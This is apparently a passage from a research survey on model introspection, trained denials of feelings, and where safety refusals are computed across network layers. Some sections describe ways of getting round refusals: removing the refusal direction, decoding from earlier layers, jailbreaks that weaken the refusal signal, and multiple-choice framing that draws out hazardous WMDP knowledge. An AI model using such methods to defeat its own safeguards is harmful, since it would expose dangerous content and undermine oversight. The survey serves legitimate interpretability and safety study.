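| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

In Llama-3.3-70B, the document pushed false positives up to 97%, so a study that tested only the injected condition would have counted Llama as a success. All three models show the late drop, but the same framing seems to release an accurate answer in two of them and, in the third, a "yes" whether or not anything was injected.

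### A default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, went further by intervening on the components that produce the denial. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injection in just under 40% of trials on average, and never when nothing had been injected. Detection rates ranged from 100% for garlic to zero for silk.

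The researchers examined the MLPs with transcoders, which approximate an MLP with a much larger set of simpler units called features. They selected the 200 features that most strongly promoted the answer "No" and called them gates. Gates tend to be most active when there is no injection. Features in the layers just after the injection, which the researchers call evidence carriers, reduce the gates' activity. There are hundreds of thousands of these carriers, and different concepts activate different ones. Disabling the carriers that feed the strongest gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

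Setting the gates back to their no-injection level cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, so the model's ability to report an injection depends on the gates being quiet. In the reverse experiment, copying the quieter gate activity from injected runs into runs with no injection made the model falsely claim to detect an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. There was no injection in those runs, so the gates could not have been holding back a true report of one. They look more like a default answer that evidence can override than a clamp on hidden knowledge.

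The strongest gate is in layer 45, about 73% of the way through the network, and the others are spread between there and the end. The gates therefore start well before the last two or three layers, where Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the signal falls in Qwen. They consider the gates a plausible counterpart to that drop, but haven't tested the connection.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) traces a related failure in a vision-language model to earlier layers. When shown a real image, the model rarely reports an injected concept correctly. Replacing the image's activations with those of a plain grey picture from layer 5 or 15 onwards restored correct reports to about 33%, close to the 34.7% for a grey image. Replacing them from layer 25 or later left the rate below 3%. In 69–77% of those later-replacement trials, the model claimed to *see* the concept, so the information reached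 the output and was attributed to the wrong source rather than suppressed.

### Refusal and preference training

Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having internal states. They removed the refusal direction from Gemma, using a weaker injection than before because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept 24.1% of the time, up from 4.6%, so in many of the new detections it didn't name the concept correctly. Four other models also improved, some only slightly. Removing a random direction generally didn't help.

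The gates kept their usual pattern after the removal, so refusal and the default "no" seem to be separate influences on the same answer. A model may have several tendencies that each favour denial, rather than a single clamp.

In a second test, the researchers used DPO to train five models on about 1,000 pairs of responses. The preferred response affirmed having internal states such as emotions, and the rejected one denied having them. This training improved detection in four of the five models. When the preferred responses instead affirmed only some functional counterpart to human feelings, detection improved in all five. False positives stayed near zero with both versions.

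Two controls tested whether style explained the gain. Training a model to sound emotional also increased its claims of detection, but false positives rose sharply. Training it to hedge had no effect. So the gain came from training models to affirm internal states rather than deny them, not from a more introspective tone. Nobody knows whether the affirmations in the training data are true of these models, yet training on them made the models more accurate about something researchers can check.

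Post-training seems to have created the model's ability to report injections accurately, rather than hiding one the base model already had, while also making the model reluctant to report them. Base Gemma claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, accurate detection first appeared after DPO, and supervised fine-tuning alone didn't produce it.

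Macar and colleagues also put the question into fiction. Gemma still had no false positives when they reversed or removed the speakers' roles, though it detected fewer injections. It confabulated when they asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, or recast the exchange as a dialogue between named characters, so these fictional framings made its self-reports less trustworthy.

### Does the model notice the injection?

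Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, argues that a "yes" may only reflect disruption. In Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, stronger steering moved the answer towards "yes" when the question was about an injected thought, and had much the same effect when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3. Godet argues that the model strongly favours "no" on such questions before steering, so almost any disturbance narrows the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits.

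The usual reply is that control questions barely move. For Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, questions with a clear answer shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same size as the real ones had almost no effect. But probabilities hide movement near zero, as a commenter on Godet's post pointed out. In vgel's original experiment, injecting "cat" raised "yes" from 0.757% to 53.125% on the injection question, and from about 0.001% to 0.005% on the controls. The changes in log-odds are

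$$\ln\frac{0.531}{0.469}-\ln\frac{0.0076}{0.992}\approx 5.0 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{0.00005}{0.00001}\approx 1.6$$

The controls shifted about a third as far as the injection question, although their probability rose by only 0.004 points. So a generic push exists, but it is too small to explain the whole effect. It can matter more when the model is unsure of the answer. In the later study, questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they shifted more than the injection question.

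Lederman and Mahowald used harder control questions in the same format as the injection question. At one setting in layer 30, a steered Qwen3-235B claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported actual injections at that layer 53.9% of the time on average, so some detection remains after allowing for this readiness to agree. But at many other layers, the steered model was as likely to say that a *different* model had received an injection as to say that it had. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between answers to these two questions as evidence of direct access to internal states. They dropped that interpretation after finding that longer prompts about the model itself also lowered detection.

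A model may detect steering without being able to identify the concept. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the concept was. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones often came much later. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but at later injection layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that detection is content-agnostic, and that correct names mostly come from the steering itself. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues describe similar generic guesses in a forum post about the Qwen-32B experiments, and say that the model struggled to name a concept without a list.

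With a list, the logit lens did recover information about which concept was present, with the best prompt yielding 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits at layer 62. Lederman and Mahowald answer that this shows a lasting trace of the concept, not that the model identifies it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point and add that the information is highest under a prompt where the model detects injections no better than chance. A logit lens can therefore find a concept in the late layers even when the model can't detect that it was injected.

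Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, narrow the claim further by comparing injections with manipulations of the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B frequently labelled the manipulated prompts as injections. Llama performed near chance even when it had a separate option for a manipulated prompt, so its "yes" may simply mean that something was unusual.

In one replication attempt, Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials, where success meant noticing the injection and naming the concept immediately while staying coherent. The attempt used only two concepts, a compressed copy of the model, and layers 70 to 100 of 126. Lederman and Mahowald tested the same model with 821 concepts and did get detections, ranging from 4.3% of coherent replies at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30. Their criterion for detection was looser, however, and correct identification did not exceed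 12.9% at any layer. The failed attempt is weak evidence against detection in general, but it shows that changing the layer, concept or criterion can easily make the effect disappear.

### Trained denial of experience

Models deny having feelings and preferences far more often than they are asked about injected bread, and these denials are much harder to interpret. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced where in training the denials arise, using small Pythia and OLMo 2 models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The stock denial is almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning made the models talk about themselves as AIs by default, and preference optimisation then suppressed their remaining claims to have an inner life. Removing the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, changed the answers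 more than any rewording of the question and eliminated much of the trained self-description. These results support the view that the denial originates in post-training, but they can't show which layers produce it.

In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured how often 115 models denied having preferences or experiences across 4,595 conversations. DeTure first asked each model what creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, then had it respond to that prompt, and finally asked what the activity had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first turns and denied experience in 18.0% of final turns. GPT-5.1 denied preferences in 5% of first turns and experience in 85% of final turns, while Llama models hardly ever denied either.

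A denial in the first turn was the best predictor of one at the end. The theme of the self-chosen prompt mattered too:

| First turn | Later denial after a consciousness-themed prompt | Later denial after another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model denied having preferences | 52.1% | 62.8% |
| Model did not deny them | 9.8% | 16.2% |

The models chose their own prompts, so the figures don't establish that creative writing makes denials less likely. The training that produces denials may also steer models away from writing about consciousness. DeTure treats a common cause of this kind, or self-selection, as the default explanation. The figures also pool models with very different habits, and the gap could arise because the models that tend to write about consciousness are the ones that rarely produce denials. Assigning the prompts at random would test whether the writing has any effect.

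DeTure also argues that training suppresses models' vocabulary of consciousness but not their tendency to return to the subject. Models that had denied having preferences wrote prompts that dwell on thresholds, archives and erasure, and another language model interpreted these themes as disguised references to consciousness. This evidence is weak, because such themes are common in imaginative writing and a story about an empty library need not describe its author.

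### Removing the denial of feelings

*The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”* (2026) tries to remove the denial from inside the network. For each model, the study computed a valence axis, the difference between average activations on pleasant and unpleasant text. Activations moved along this axis with the prompt's content even when the model gave the same flat denial. The study then forced each model to give both a denial and a non-denial to the same prompt, used these responses to extract a denial direction, and removed it.

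After the removal, the self-reports of 4 of the 16 models began to vary with the situation. Qwen 2.5 72B had answered both good and bad news by saying it has no feelings. It now reported gratitude and relief at a cancer in remission, sorrow at children trapped in a flood, and composure when asked to sort 500 records. All four were Qwen or Yi models, and one was a modified copy of another. In most of the other models, the denial stayed, the output collapsed, or the new answer was the same in every situation.

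In the models where the method worked, the denial direction was strongest 50–65% of the way through the network, so their denials aren't imposed at the last layers. But the method requires a direction that peaks in the middle, and a model whose denial does depend on its last layers might be one of the failures.

It is unclear whether the new answers report the model's internal states, because a text predictor would also write a sorrowful reply to sad news for any character with feelings. One test does link the answers to the activations. When the experimenters held the model's position on the valence axis fixed, its answers again stopped varying. But that axis tracks whether the *text* is pleasant, so fixing it could flatten the tone of a reply whether or not the reply described a state of the model.

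A toy model from the same project shows how a report can follow a trained disposition without revealing a feeling. The experimenters trained a small transformer on scripted conversations in which a fish describes its feelings, then trained it to deny having any. When a question included a situation, such as being given food, the model still described feelings, without any intervention. Steering also removed the denial from its answers to direct questions. In a sense, the framing released suppressed content, but that content came from a Python script that generated sentences about a fish.

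### Why feelings have no answer key

In concept-injection experiments, the experimenter knows whether a concept was injected, which one, and how strongly. Researchers can therefore count hits and false positives and repeat the trial with random noise, which is how they could tell that the same document helped Qwen and misled Llama. In experiments on feelings, the experimenter knows only what the prompt contained and how the activations changed. No independent evidence establishes that a position on the valence axis is a feeling, so "I feel relieved" and "I have no feelings" can't be scored as right or wrong. For this reason, DeTure claims to measure whether a model's statements are coherent, not whether they are accurate.

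Šekrst treats a self-report as evidence only if it is about the system that produces it and depends on the state it describes. Injection experiments can test the second condition by changing the state and checking whether the answer changes. For feelings, there is no agreed state to change, and the answer may depend on little more than the training data and the prompt. By Šekrst's conditions, a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. Removing a denial of feelings also can't show that the model was suppressing something, because nobody has established that there was a feeling to suppress.

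## Where refusal of dangerous questions is computed

Refusals of dangerous questions are easier to study than denials of feelings, because some dangerous questions have known answers and researchers can test whether the model knows them. Suppression that happened only in the last layers would also matter most for these questions, because the dangerous content would be intact in all the earlier layers and anyone able to interfere with the last ones could extract it.

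### Decoding before the last layers

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *Who's asking?* that safety tuning leaves harmful content in the network and adds safeguards at particular layers. To test this, they collected harmful requests that two open models had refused, 169 for Llama 2 13B and 157 for Vicuna 13B. They then sent the residual stream from one of the first five layers straight to the end of the network. Human raters judged more of the resulting replies harmful, particularly Vicuna's, but also more of them uninformative, because the text was less fluent.

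In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to later layers of Llama 2's chat model, using 100 requests that a language model had reworded to look less obviously harmful. The chat model normally responded to 39% of them. Decoding from the layers after layer 13 (of 40) raised this to 56%. The researchers concluded that harmful information is often present in earlier layers even when the model's text is safe.

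The method can't quite support that conclusion, because only the first token of each reply came from the earlier layer. The full network, including its last layers, generated the rest. The logit lens shows mostly nonsense in the first few layers of a model like GPT-2, so layer 5 is unlikely to have held an answer. More likely, an unusual first token replaced the normal opening of a refusal, and the full network continued from there. This would show that the network can produce the content and that refusals depend heavily on how the reply begins, but not where in the network the content forms.

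The 56% is also less impressive than it looks, because it counts a request as answered if decoding from any of the 13 tested layers produced a response. The best single layer, layer 25, reached only 40%, compared with 39% with no intervention. Ghandeharioun and colleagues infer that different layers block different requests. They may be right, but 13 varied attempts will usually produce more responses than one attempt regardless. A fairer baseline would have given the unmodified model 13 attempts, each with a different first token. An output also counted as a response if it only began an answer or showed willingness to give one, so these figures don't measure whether the content was correct.

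### How the model represents the user

The other half of the study concerns who the model takes the user to be. The researchers built steering vectors for traits such as selfishness and altruism and applied them at layer 13, where steering had the largest effect. Their preprint gives these response rates on the same 100 requests:

| Change to the model's activations | Requests answered |
|---|---|
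| None | 39% |
| Steering away from refusal | 42% |
| Steering towards "the user prefers coffee to tea" (a control) | 45% |
| Steering away from "the user is selfish" | 53% |

With 100 requests, the standard error on the 39% is about 5 points, so steering away from refusal had no clear effect. Even the coffee vector did slightly better. Only the largest persona effects are clearly bigger than this error. Stating a trait in the prompt was less effective than steering, and most of these statements made no difference or led to more refusals.

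To find out why the persona mattered, the researchers inserted the steered activations into a new prompt that asked about the user's motives. After steering away from selfishness, the model was more likely to call the motives good and described the requests as more innocent. So the persona seems to act about a third of the way through the network, by changing how the model interprets the request. If role-play weakens refusals in a similar way, the model may never form a refusal for its last layers to enforce.

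### The refusal direction

Also in 2024, Arditi and colleagues published the measure on which most later work relies. For each layer $\ell$, it subtracts the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $N$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at a chosen token position. Features equally common in both sets cancel out, leaving the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction suppresses refusals, while adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests.

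*COSMIC* (2025) makes the same comparison at every layer and at the last five token positions after the user's instruction, then selects one layer and position for its interventions. Epifantsev and colleagues define the two sets differently, comparing prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered. Since safety-trained models refuse most harmful prompts, the two definitions usually agree. But a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones could represent the harm, the coming refusal, or a mixture of both.

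### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished how models encode harmfulness from how they encode refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They examined two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the formatting markers that follow it. The model has processed the whole request by the first position. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

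At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it accepted resembled those of other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting markers that follow, they resembled those of other accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse. The second position is later in the text, not deeper in the network, so the finding doesn't by itself show that refusal is computed in the last layers.

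The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that "No", which sounds like a refusal, meant the request was safe.

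With a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence that the model's judgement hadn't changed, because the refusal direction may just promote the word "No". In an example from the paper's conference slides, the request was plainly harmful, but adding the refusal direction made the model answer that it could *not* cause harm. This suggests that the direction promoted negative wording, at least in this test.

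A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, lower the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but describes jailbreaks as suppressing both before the model starts its reply.

The two signals may also have different origins. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory forum post, compares saved copies of a model from different stages of training. Harmfulness directions taken from late-pretraining copies steer the finished assistant a little, and those taken from any stage of post-training steer it much more. The model therefore seems to represent harm in some form before safety training, which strengthens the connection between that representation and behaviour.

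### The same question with and without answer options

None of this shows that a model knows the answers it refuses to give. Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether it does, using WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also asked each question without the answer options, ten times to Llama-3.1-8B and eight times to Qwen3-8B. Llama refused these open-ended questions about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%.

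Both models almost never refused when the options were present. Their accuracy was about the same whether or not they refused the question in open form. Llama did roughly as well on questions it refused most of the time as on questions it never refused. If ignorance caused the refusals, accuracy should have been lower on the refused questions.

But recognising the right option is easier than recalling an answer. Guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and earlier work found that models can use clues in the options without seeing the question. The result is good evidence that Llama has some knowledge relevant to the questions it refuses, but it doesn't show that the model could write out a correct answer if nothing stopped it.

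The study also used the tuned lens to compare how Llama's replies to open and multiple-choice questions develop across its 32 layers. It used the token "I" as a proxy for refusal, since "I" opened 99.5% of the model's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. When the question is open, the probability of "I" rises from about layer 11 until about layer 25. When the question is multiple-choice, the probability of "I" stays near zero, while that of the correct letter jumps at layers 15–18.

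The researchers trained the open-form lens on prompts that the model sometimes refuses, which can make refusals appear too early, so the true starting point could be later than layer 11. But the refusal direction, which doesn't depend on the lens, points to the same depth. Similarity to it peaks at layer 11, with these values:

| Prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction |
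|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Usually refused WMDP questions, open form | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | about 0.035 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

By this measure, a hazardous question with answer options looks almost like a harmless one. The effect of the multiple-choice format is already present at layer 11, well before the last layers. The format therefore seems to keep the refusal from building up, rather than removing a block near the output.

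Most of the effect came from the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly with options, this instruction cut the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. A sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Part of the drop from the one-letter instruction occurs simply because a one-letter reply can't begin with "I cannot". That doesn't explain why the activations at layer 11 differ, but part of that difference could arise because the two prompts ask for different kinds of output.

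### Do the answer-selecting heads hold refusal back?

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. They disabled the ten attention heads, roughly in layers 24–31, that most strongly promote the answer letters. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, this lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.64 and raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little.

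They take this as direct evidence of competition, but the softmax could produce the same result without any suppression of refusal. The change in the odds of "I" against the correct letter is

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.64} - \ln\frac{0.0075}{0.77} \approx 2.1$$

A fall of 2.1 in the letter's logit would account for this, even if the logit of "I" didn't change. The researchers selected these heads because they raise the letters' logits, so disabling them should lower those logits. To show that the heads hold refusal back, the study would need to report that the logit of "I" rose relative to the other tokens. The model also still preferred the correct letter by a wide margin, so little refusal returned.

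The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker throughout. Its similarities to the refusal direction are all close to zero, and only 67 of its questions fall into the refused groups used for that comparison. Disabling the corresponding heads barely affected the answer letter and didn't bring back the refusal. The behavioural result holds in both models, but the explanation of what happens inside them relies mainly on evidence from Llama.

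### Where the refusal takes hold

Other methods also place the start of a refusal well before the last layers. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two reasons for refusing. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on matched topics. Each set had a question about something fictional or unverifiable, a request for something harmful or private, and an answerable version of each. Subtracting the answerable version from its counterpart gave a direction for each kind of refusal.

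In all six models, the two directions were most alike between 25% and 50% of the way through the network, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. The component specific to "I don't know" refusals stayed near zero for most of the network and became distinct only in the final layers. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify" because the decision to refuse comes before the reason for it.

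Similarity alone doesn't establish the "commit" half of this, because the models might just represent both kinds of prompt as unusual at that depth. Steering supports it more strongly, since adding either direction at the layer of greatest similarity generally made the models refuse more of the answerable prompts, by a lot in Llama and a little in Gemma. The "specify" half may happen earlier than it appears to. The measurements aren't adjusted for the size of the activations, which tends to grow from layer to layer, so a modest early difference could look like nothing. Probes did find an asymmetry between the two kinds of refusal from the early layers on. A probe trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy.

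In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tried to find where safety training stores the tendency to refuse. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training, then counted how many harmful prompts the hybrid refused. They used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the model without safety training answered.

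| Weights copied | RealSafe-R1-7B into its base (100 prompts) | Safety-tuned Llama into Llama-3.1-8B (30 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 1 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half | 24 | 18 |
| Second half | 44 | 0 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 5 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 21 |

If training had made the last layers suppress answers, copying the last five layers from one model into another should have transferred most of the refusals. It transferred 8 refusals in one pair of models and none in the other. The clearest pattern is that MLP weights matter much more than attention weights, though in the first pair copying the MLP weights also made the resulting model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

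Zong and colleagues also conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network, because when they copied MLPs four layers at a time, layers 8–11 worked best. The evidence for this is weaker. In the larger test, copying layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, while copying layers 20–23 produced 11. In that pair of models, the second half of the network transferred nearly twice as many refusals as the first half, but in the other pair only the first half had any effect on these prompts. Refusal seems to depend on weights at many depths working together. Locating those weights also doesn't show where the decision to refuse forms, since a late layer may depend on an early one for its input.

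### What the last layers add

If the middle layers compute much of the decision to refuse, the later ones may mostly turn it into words. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) examined this in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, using the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT. They identified features associated with harmful content (directions that a separate tool extracts from the activations) and removed 250 of them at one of three layers. A language model then graded the replies to harmful prompts for compliance, from 0 to 5.

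Removing features at layer 9 barely affected compliance (+0.05), while removing them at layer 20 raised it by 0.85 and at layer 31 by 0.75. The leading features at layer 31 had to do with apologies and warnings, and removing them often changed the model's objection from a first-person "I cannot" to a general warning about the request. This fits the idea that later layers handle the wording, but they evidently also affect whether the model refuses. Layer 31 is only about three-quarters of the way through the model, and the experiment did not test the last ten layers. Each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts.

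Earlier layers can also affect how a refusal is worded. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction at layer 20 while the model answered questions about its hidden instructions, which it normally declines to reveal. The model still declined, but it talked about danger and harm. Such words and phrases rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. Some of the rise comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which were included in the count.

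*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a different kind of refusal, in which the model says it doesn't know. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe can identify these replies. The ten tokens that score highest along the probe's direction are all forms of "as", a typical opening for this model's refusals. The paper describes the signal as a late-layer commitment to an opening word, not a general representation of what the model knows.

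Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, show a late effect opposite to the clamp. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from Llama and Qwen. On harmful requests, the deep layers lowered the rank of refusal openings such as "Sorry" and raised that of "Okay" and "Alright". In the last layer, those two words held nearly all the probability. This happened whether the model went on to refuse or comply, so the first token is a poor predictor of the eventual decision in these models.

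This may be late suppression of a *refusal*, but a token's rank also falls when other tokens overtake it, and these models begin nearly all their reasoning with words like "Okay". Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning models' refusal signal partly tracked that of comparable non-reasoning models during the prompt, then dropped at the first generated token. In the Llama-based model, the signal also dropped noticeably on harmless requests, so the drop may come from the switch into reasoning and have little to do with safety.

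The opening that the last layers produce can still affect whether the model refuses, even when it doesn't reflect a decision the model has already made. Making the Llama-based model start its reasoning with the word "Safety" reduced the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response from 37% to 4%. In the smaller Qwen-based model, the share fell from 49% to 20%.

### Is the block late?

In the models researchers have examined, which have at most 14 billion parameters, a refusal usually starts to form between a quarter and a half of the way through the network. Interventions at that depth change whether the model refuses, so on this evidence "late-layer" is a poor description of safety refusals.

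Late layers do contribute to refusal, and not only by choosing its wording. In Qwen3-8B, the refusal keeps building almost to the final layer, and removing features three-quarters of the way through Gemma-2 still weakens refusals. There could also be a separate safeguard in the last few layers, because none of these studies disabled a suspected one during an open-ended refusal and checked whether the model then answered correctly. The experiment on Llama's attention heads intervened at about the right depth, but it used multiple-choice questions, which the model was already answering.

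## Survey answers withheld on sensitive cultural questions

Pollsters have asked people in Jordan whether homosexuality is justifiable. Researchers can therefore check a model's answer about Jordanian opinion against survey data, including an answer that the model declined to give. There is no correct answer to check against when the question asks for the model's own opinion.

*The Alignment Veto*, the study whose probes came up earlier, does this on a large scale. It builds on a benchmark that Zahraei and Asgari (2025) introduced in *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*. The benchmark has 864 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, and covers 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The 2025 paper found that models sometimes refused a question while their probabilities strongly favoured one option. Because a strong preference may still be inaccurate,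 *The Alignment Veto* compared 26 models with 1.53 million human survey responses. It concentrates on 29 sensitive questions about topics such as homosexuality, religious tolerance and the role of women.

### Scoring an answer the model never gave

The study's accuracy score is the normalised value alignment score (NVAS). For a single question it is

$$\mathrm{NVAS} = 1 - \frac{|v_{\text{model}} - v_{\text{human}}|}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

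where $v_{\text{model}}$ is the model's answer, $v_{\text{human}}$ is the average answer in the survey, and the denominator is the length of the answer scale. A perfect match scores 1.

A refusal leaves $v_{\text{model}}$ empty. To fill it, Zahraei and Asgari take the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer digits at the first token of its reply, rescale them to add up to 1, and compute the expected value:

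$$v_{\text{model}} = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

The resulting score is called EV-NVAS. Suppose a question uses a scale from 1 to 4 and the human average is 2.0. A model that answers 4 scores $1 - 2/3 \approx 0.33$. Another model refuses, but its rescaled probabilities for options 1 to 4 are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Their expected value is 1.8, so the withheld answer scores $1 - 0.2/3 \approx 0.93$.

These probabilities come from the model's output, after the last layer, so if they contain a good answer, the last layers can't have scrambled it. Either the opening of a refusal scored higher than every digit, or something lowered all the digits together. Rescaling removes the difference between these cases, so EV-NVAS can be evidence of suppression but can't show where in the network it happens.

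### A small advantage for withheld answers

On the sensitive questions, withheld distributions scored 0.718 and freely given answers scored 0.690, a small gap equivalent to less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The withheld distributions scored higher in 19 of the 23 aligned models.

Part of the gap could come from the scoring. Unlike a stated answer, an expected value can fall between two options. If the model in the example had picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities, it would have scored 0.73 on average, not 0.93. This could affect the count of 19 models, which compares expected values for refusals with stated answers. But Zahraei and Asgari also compared refusals with answers to the same question using expected values for both, and there was still a gap of 0.025 (p = 0.025), so uneven scoring isn't the whole explanation.

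A flat distribution can also be mistaken for knowledge. In the example, a model that gave all four options equal probability would have an expected value of 2.5 and score 0.83. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on US census questions. Averaging over different orders of the options moved the models' answers towards a uniform distribution, and the models seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

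If refusing models have flatter probabilities, the same thing could happen in *The Alignment Veto*. Three language models rated all 864 questions for sensitivity, and the 222 highest-rated ones included the original 29. On these 222 questions, the gap in average answers vanished (−0.000), but withheld distributions still resembled the spread of human opinion more closely than the distributions behind freely given answers did. Extra flatness could produce both results. However, the English-language distributions on the 29 questions averaged only 0.63 to 0.77 bits of entropy, depending on the framing, while a flat distribution over four options has 2 bits. Separate entropy figures for the refusals would help show whether their distributions are flatter.

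Zahraei and Asgari conclude that the effect is specific to the topics safety training targets most directly. That is plausible, but a gap this small on 29 questions could also be partly due to chance.

Refused questions aren't a random sample either. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused the two most value-laden items in a survey, while AceGPT, an Arabic-focused model, refused one on national pride. Comparing refusals with answers to the same question controls for this, but the countries and models in the two groups can still differ, and models that refuse often contribute more of the refusals. Comparisons within a single model avoid the imbalance between models. On the original 29 questions, the withheld distribution was closer to the human one in 11 of 17 models. Chance alone would produce 11 or more about one time in six.

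The readout may be unreliable when a model refuses. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option favoured at the first token with the answer in the full text. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two disagreed on up to 66% of opinion questions, and refusals were a major reason. For the models in *The Alignment Veto*, the two agreed 92.5% of the time, but this could be checked only on questions the models answered. The scores also depend on how the options are labelled. When Zahraei and Asgari reversed the labels for one model, Tulu-3-8B-DPO, its score on a sensitive question changed by 0.147 on average, about five times the main gap.

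Mislabelled refusals are less of a concern. Human reviewers found that 27% of a sample of 500 responses labelled as refusals contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. Excluding the likely errors raised the same-question gap from 0.025 to 0.030, so the errors did not create the gap.

Even if the gap is real, the withheld content may not be detailed knowledge of each country. In most models, the withheld distribution favoured the most common answer in the country named in the prompt little or no more than the most common answers in other countries.

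### Refusal during training

The study also followed OLMo-32B, an open model with published checkpoints, through its training:

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.205 | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 0.186 | 0.670 |
| Final model | 0.357 | 0.667 |

After supervised fine-tuning, refusals nearly quadrupled while accuracy rose and then held steady. Zahraei and Asgari take this as evidence that training blocks access to the knowledge without erasing it. The base model's 20.5% refusal rate probably has a different cause, since nobody had trained that model to refuse, and base models often fail to answer in the requested form.

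The accuracy column covers only the questions each model answered, so a model that had lost its knowledge of the questions it now refuses would produce the same figures. The researchers also checked a fixed set of questions that all four stages of a smaller model, OLMo-7B, had answered, and accuracy on these rose from 0.513 to 0.581. This rules out a change in the mix of questions as the cause of the improvement, but the check excludes every refused question, which is where erasure would matter. The researchers accept that gating and erasure may both be happening.

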